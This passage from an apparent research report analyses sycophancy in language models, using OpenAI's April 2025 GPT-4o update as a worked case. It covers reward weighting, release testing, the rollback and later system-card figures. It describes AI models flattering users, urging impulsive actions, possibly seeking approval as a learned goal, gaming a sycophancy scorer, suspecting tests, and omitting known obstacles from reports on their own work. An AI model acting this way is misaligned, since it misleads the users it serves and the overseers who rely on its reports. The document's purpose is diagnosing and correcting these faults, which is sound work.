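5. **Test with the raters and detectors kept out of training.** They have not shaped the new model, so it has had no chance to learn their particular weaknesses.

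Collecting new ratings doesn't change the model, so the second and third steps can overlap. The audit then need not add much delay, as long as nobody retrains the only copy of the model.

The final test can use the design in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which asks each question with no suggested answer, with a correct one and with a wrong one. The first condition shows whether the model knows the answer, the second reveals overcorrection and the third reveals flattery. The preserved model should take the same test, because the wording of a challenge affects the results. When *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* added a specific wrong answer to its challenges, every model gave way more often, though the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. A 15% rate of giving way therefore means little without the preserved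 model's rate on identical prompts.

### When the harm is immediate

This order assumes that the developer can wait. If the model is encouraging people to stop taking their medication, the developer should protect users first and investigate afterwards. The quickest remedy is usually to restore an earlier version, as a major provider did after a personality update that Ibrahim and colleagues mention. A rollback leaves the faulty model intact, so the audit can still go ahead. If the product keeps learning from users' votes, the developer should also suspend that training, because each new round may strengthen the fault.

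An added instruction not to flatter is also quick and reversible, but the modest gains in the study of Chinese models suggest that it won't be enough to stop serious harm. Hasty retraining is riskier because it can make the model contrary or hide a learned goal, and an exhausted team under public pressure is unlikely to test carefully for either.

Sometimes the developer has no safe version to restore, perhaps because the earlier model had the same fault or because users depend on something only the new one can do. The developer can then withdraw the affected feature, or quickly retrain a copy of the model and treat the result as temporary. Deciding whether to roll back is harder when the flattery is milder. Cheng and colleagues found effects after a single conversation, so the model can affect more users during each week of an audit. A developer with millions of users may therefore roll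 back for flattery that a small tutoring company could safely study for a month.

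## A worked case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users. The public facts best fit a fault in the objective, though a fault in the feedback channel is also possible. They provide almost no evidence about what the model had learned to pursue.

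OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. A commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". Most of the detail comes from the second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

### What changed in training

For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. OpenAI sets the weight of each signal.

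The April update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The first account describes such votes as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models, so the update may have given them a larger role rather than introduced them.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or a description of the primary signal.

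A weighted sum shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. If the total reward is $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, its tilt towards agreeing with users who are wrong is the same weighted sum of the separate tilts:

$$\Delta = \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has a tilt of −0.5, so it favours correction, and that users' votes have a tilt of +1. Giving the votes 20% of the weight brings the total to $0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.2$. Suppose also that a second change adds 0.3 to the tilt. For a model that starts out agreeing with mistaken users 40% of the time, training at $\beta = 4$ gives:

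| Changes included | Tilt | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 8% |
| Users' votes only | −0.2 | 23% |
| Second change only | −0.2 | 23% |
| Both | +0.1 | 50% |

With either change alone, training still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start, but with both, it makes the model more sycophantic. A developer who measured sycophancy would have noticed the rise from 8% to 23%, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process.

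### What the checks showed before release

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too nice to ordinary users.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new model. The company looked at their votes, their choices between paired replies and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

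The expert testers, who talk to each model at length before launch, were less comfortable with the update. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

OpenAI had to choose between the expert testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, which it later said was the wrong call. The A/B result deserved less weight than it got, because the test counted thumbs-up votes, which training had just rewarded the model for winning. Approval would have risen whether the replies had become more useful or more flattering. The testers were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles, the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, so their doubts were more independent evidence than another favourable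 vote count.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI was right to act before investigating because so many users were exposed.

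### Would better ratings have removed the flattery?

The first diagnostic test is to retrain the model on trusted ratings, but OpenAI reported no such run. The nearest substitute is to compare the update with the more balanced version it replaced. That comparison suggests that something in the update caused the problem, but the two versions differed in several ways, so it can't isolate the effect of the users' votes.

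OpenAI was well placed to do better. If the three changes it named were the only ones, there were eight possible combinations, and its normal procedure would already have produced models for five of them: no changes, each change alone, and all three together. Testing those five models for sycophancy would have taken little extra work, and would have shown whether the votes caused most of the sycophancy alone or only in combination with the other changes. A further run, with the votes replaced by expert ratings of the same replies, would have completed the test.

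Supervised fine-tuning needs checking too. Yang and colleagues found that an intermediate stage of training lowered the rate at which SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers to 24.5%, but supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled it. The April update involved new post-training and fresher data, so some of the flattery could have come from examples that nobody had rated. OpenAI's emphasis on users' votes is plausible, but its published evidence doesn't rule out this other source.

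Memory, like the user profiles in the Meta study, can increase flattery after training, regardless of the ratings. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### A wrong objective or influenced users?

The main evidence for a fault in the objective is how the reward signals were weighted. The Model Spec specified the right behaviour, but the reward gave more influence to a signal that can favour agreeable replies and less to one that restrained them. OpenAI's own complaint about short-term feedback also supports this reading.

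The fault can be read as one in the feedback channel because the people voting on the replies were the users those replies could influence. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and reads that the plan is courageous may vote for the reply because it has changed their view of the plan.

This reading is less plausible for the training stage, because the votes used to train the update must have come from people talking to earlier models, which presumably flattered them less. The A/B testers were voting on the new model itself, so influence on raters may have done more to get the update through its release test than to create the flattery. If OpenAI had kept the update and continued training on new votes, the influenced votes would have entered training too.

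The second diagnostic test would show how much each fault contributed by comparing raters who had seen the model's persuasion with raters who had not. The expert testers can't serve as the second group because they talked to the model, so it could have influenced them too. They also differed from users in training, standards and what they had at stake. Their disagreement with the users is therefore consistent with both explanations.

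On balance, a fault in the objective is the better supported explanation, because OpenAI chose the weights and reports a mechanism that doesn't require the model to influence its raters. But the two faults can coexist, and lowering the weight on votes would have helped with both.

### Why the rollback left the learned goal untested

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. This definition assumes that the fault is in the model's learned goal. Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say whether that was true of this model, which may only have picked up a gushing style.

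The third diagnostic test would have checked whether the updated model still flattered users when approval brought no reward. Restoring the old version removed the updated model from use, as intended, but produced no information about the updated model.

OpenAI says the Sunday-night prompt change mitigated much of the negative impact, but this also doesn't show whether the model had a flattering habit or was seeking approval. A model with the habit could follow an instruction to be more restrained, and so could a model that seeks approval, since it could infer from the instruction what its developer now approves of.

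The restored version was not a clean baseline either. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions well before April and that the update made this much worse. If so, both versions may have been disposed to seek approval, and the update may only have strengthened that disposition. A proper diagnosis would have included testing the older model on the same prompts.

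### What OpenAI changed

Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern the reward or the release process. The table matches them to the faults and includes one measure from the training of GPT-5, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Change | Fault it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give long-term satisfaction much more weight in feedback | Objective, and partly channel | Users may never find out that the advice was bad |
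| Refine training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy | Objective | A prompt leaves the reward as it was |
| Score replies for sycophancy and use the score as a reward (GPT-5) | Objective | The model can learn whatever flattery the scorer misses |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Channel, at the release stage | The experts also talk to the model |
| Test for sycophancy before release, and let behaviour problems block a launch | None directly, but it can detect all three | A bad score doesn't reveal the cause |
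| Let more users test models early, including volunteers in an "alpha" phase | None directly | Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone |
| Offer custom instructions and a choice of personalities | Objective, where users want different things | Some users will choose the flatterer |

The commitment to block launches is probably the most valuable of these. OpenAI said the commitment would apply even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good, as happened in April. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces an update. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it.

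OpenAI gave the feedback channel less attention. Waiting for long-term satisfaction could help, because some users will have seen the consequences by then, but OpenAI gave no details of how it would measure this. It also kept using users' preferences in the product. GPT-5 launched with a router that picks a model for each message, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include measured correctness and how often users prefer a response. If people prefer the more flattering of two models, the router could learn to send their messages to it, though the correctness signal should counter this when a question has a checkable answer.

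None of the changes addresses a learned goal.

### The sycophancy figures since then

OpenAI published its clearest figures on sycophancy with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). The fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040, reductions of 64% and 72%. In early A/B tests, graders reviewing a random sample of real replies found sycophancy 69% less prevalent with the fast model for free users and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

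The results on real traffic roughly match the offline ones, which is encouraging. But the baseline was the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, so the figures don't measure recovery from the April incident. The online results are also relative, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%, and OpenAI did not say which.

OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and did not say whether the evaluation used an independent scorer. If it used the same one, GPT-5 had been trained to do well on something close to the test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, accepts that making obvious flattery subtler is a large short-term improvement, but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. OpenAI also gave no matching figure for how often GPT-5 disputed users who were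 right, so readers can't tell how much the improvement was offset by more of these mistakes.

Later system cards focus on related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant. The 2026 cards include versions of this evaluation in which simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model and a grader counts the replies that comply with policy.

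The safety, health and hallucination chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, contain no sycophancy score. The same is true of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT's default models, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. On emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol performed about the same as its predecessor, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

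These results can't extend the GPT-5 series, because a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still tell a student that a bad proof is excellent. The prompts, grader and unit of measurement also differ, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

OpenAI released its latest models in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through their system card chapter by chapter and lists no section on sycophancy. He skips what he finds unimportant, so this is only weak evidence that the card doesn't measure it. He also reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Such omissions could win better ratings, as they did for the booking assistant in the manipulation experiment.

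OpenAI already has a method that could compare sycophancy across models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically labelled the results for disallowed content and deception. It could test for sycophancy in the same way, using one set of conversations and one grader for GPT-5, GPT-6.2, the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and the version before that. OpenAI found that this method can give inaccurate absolute rates even when a model rewrites its own replies, so the ranking of the models would be more trustworthy than any single percentage.

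### The remedies OpenAI did not report

Neither account mentions decoupled feedback, such as having outsiders rate the conversations on which users had voted. OpenAI could have tested whether it was needed with a small study that showed users an independent answer to their question some days after they had approved a reply, then asked them to vote again. If many withdrew their approval, the original reply had probably influenced them, and separating the rating from the conversation would have been worth the expense. If they still preferred the flattering reply after seeing the alternative, the better remedy would have been to give their votes less weight.

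The accounts also don't mention an alignment audit of the withdrawn model or any training to correct a learned goal of seeking approval. These steps would have been justified if the flattery had persisted after retraining without the votes, continued when the model was told that only accuracy counted, and been absent from the earlier version on the same prompts.

An audit would have been difficult in 2025, and it may be harder now because newer models seem more likely to suspect a test. When OpenAI simulated internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI now also measures how often its models reason about how they will be graded, which is more direct evidence about the learned goal than any sycophancy score. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced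 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment from inside the company. If OpenAI still has the April 2025 model, these groups could run the tests on it that nobody has yet reported.
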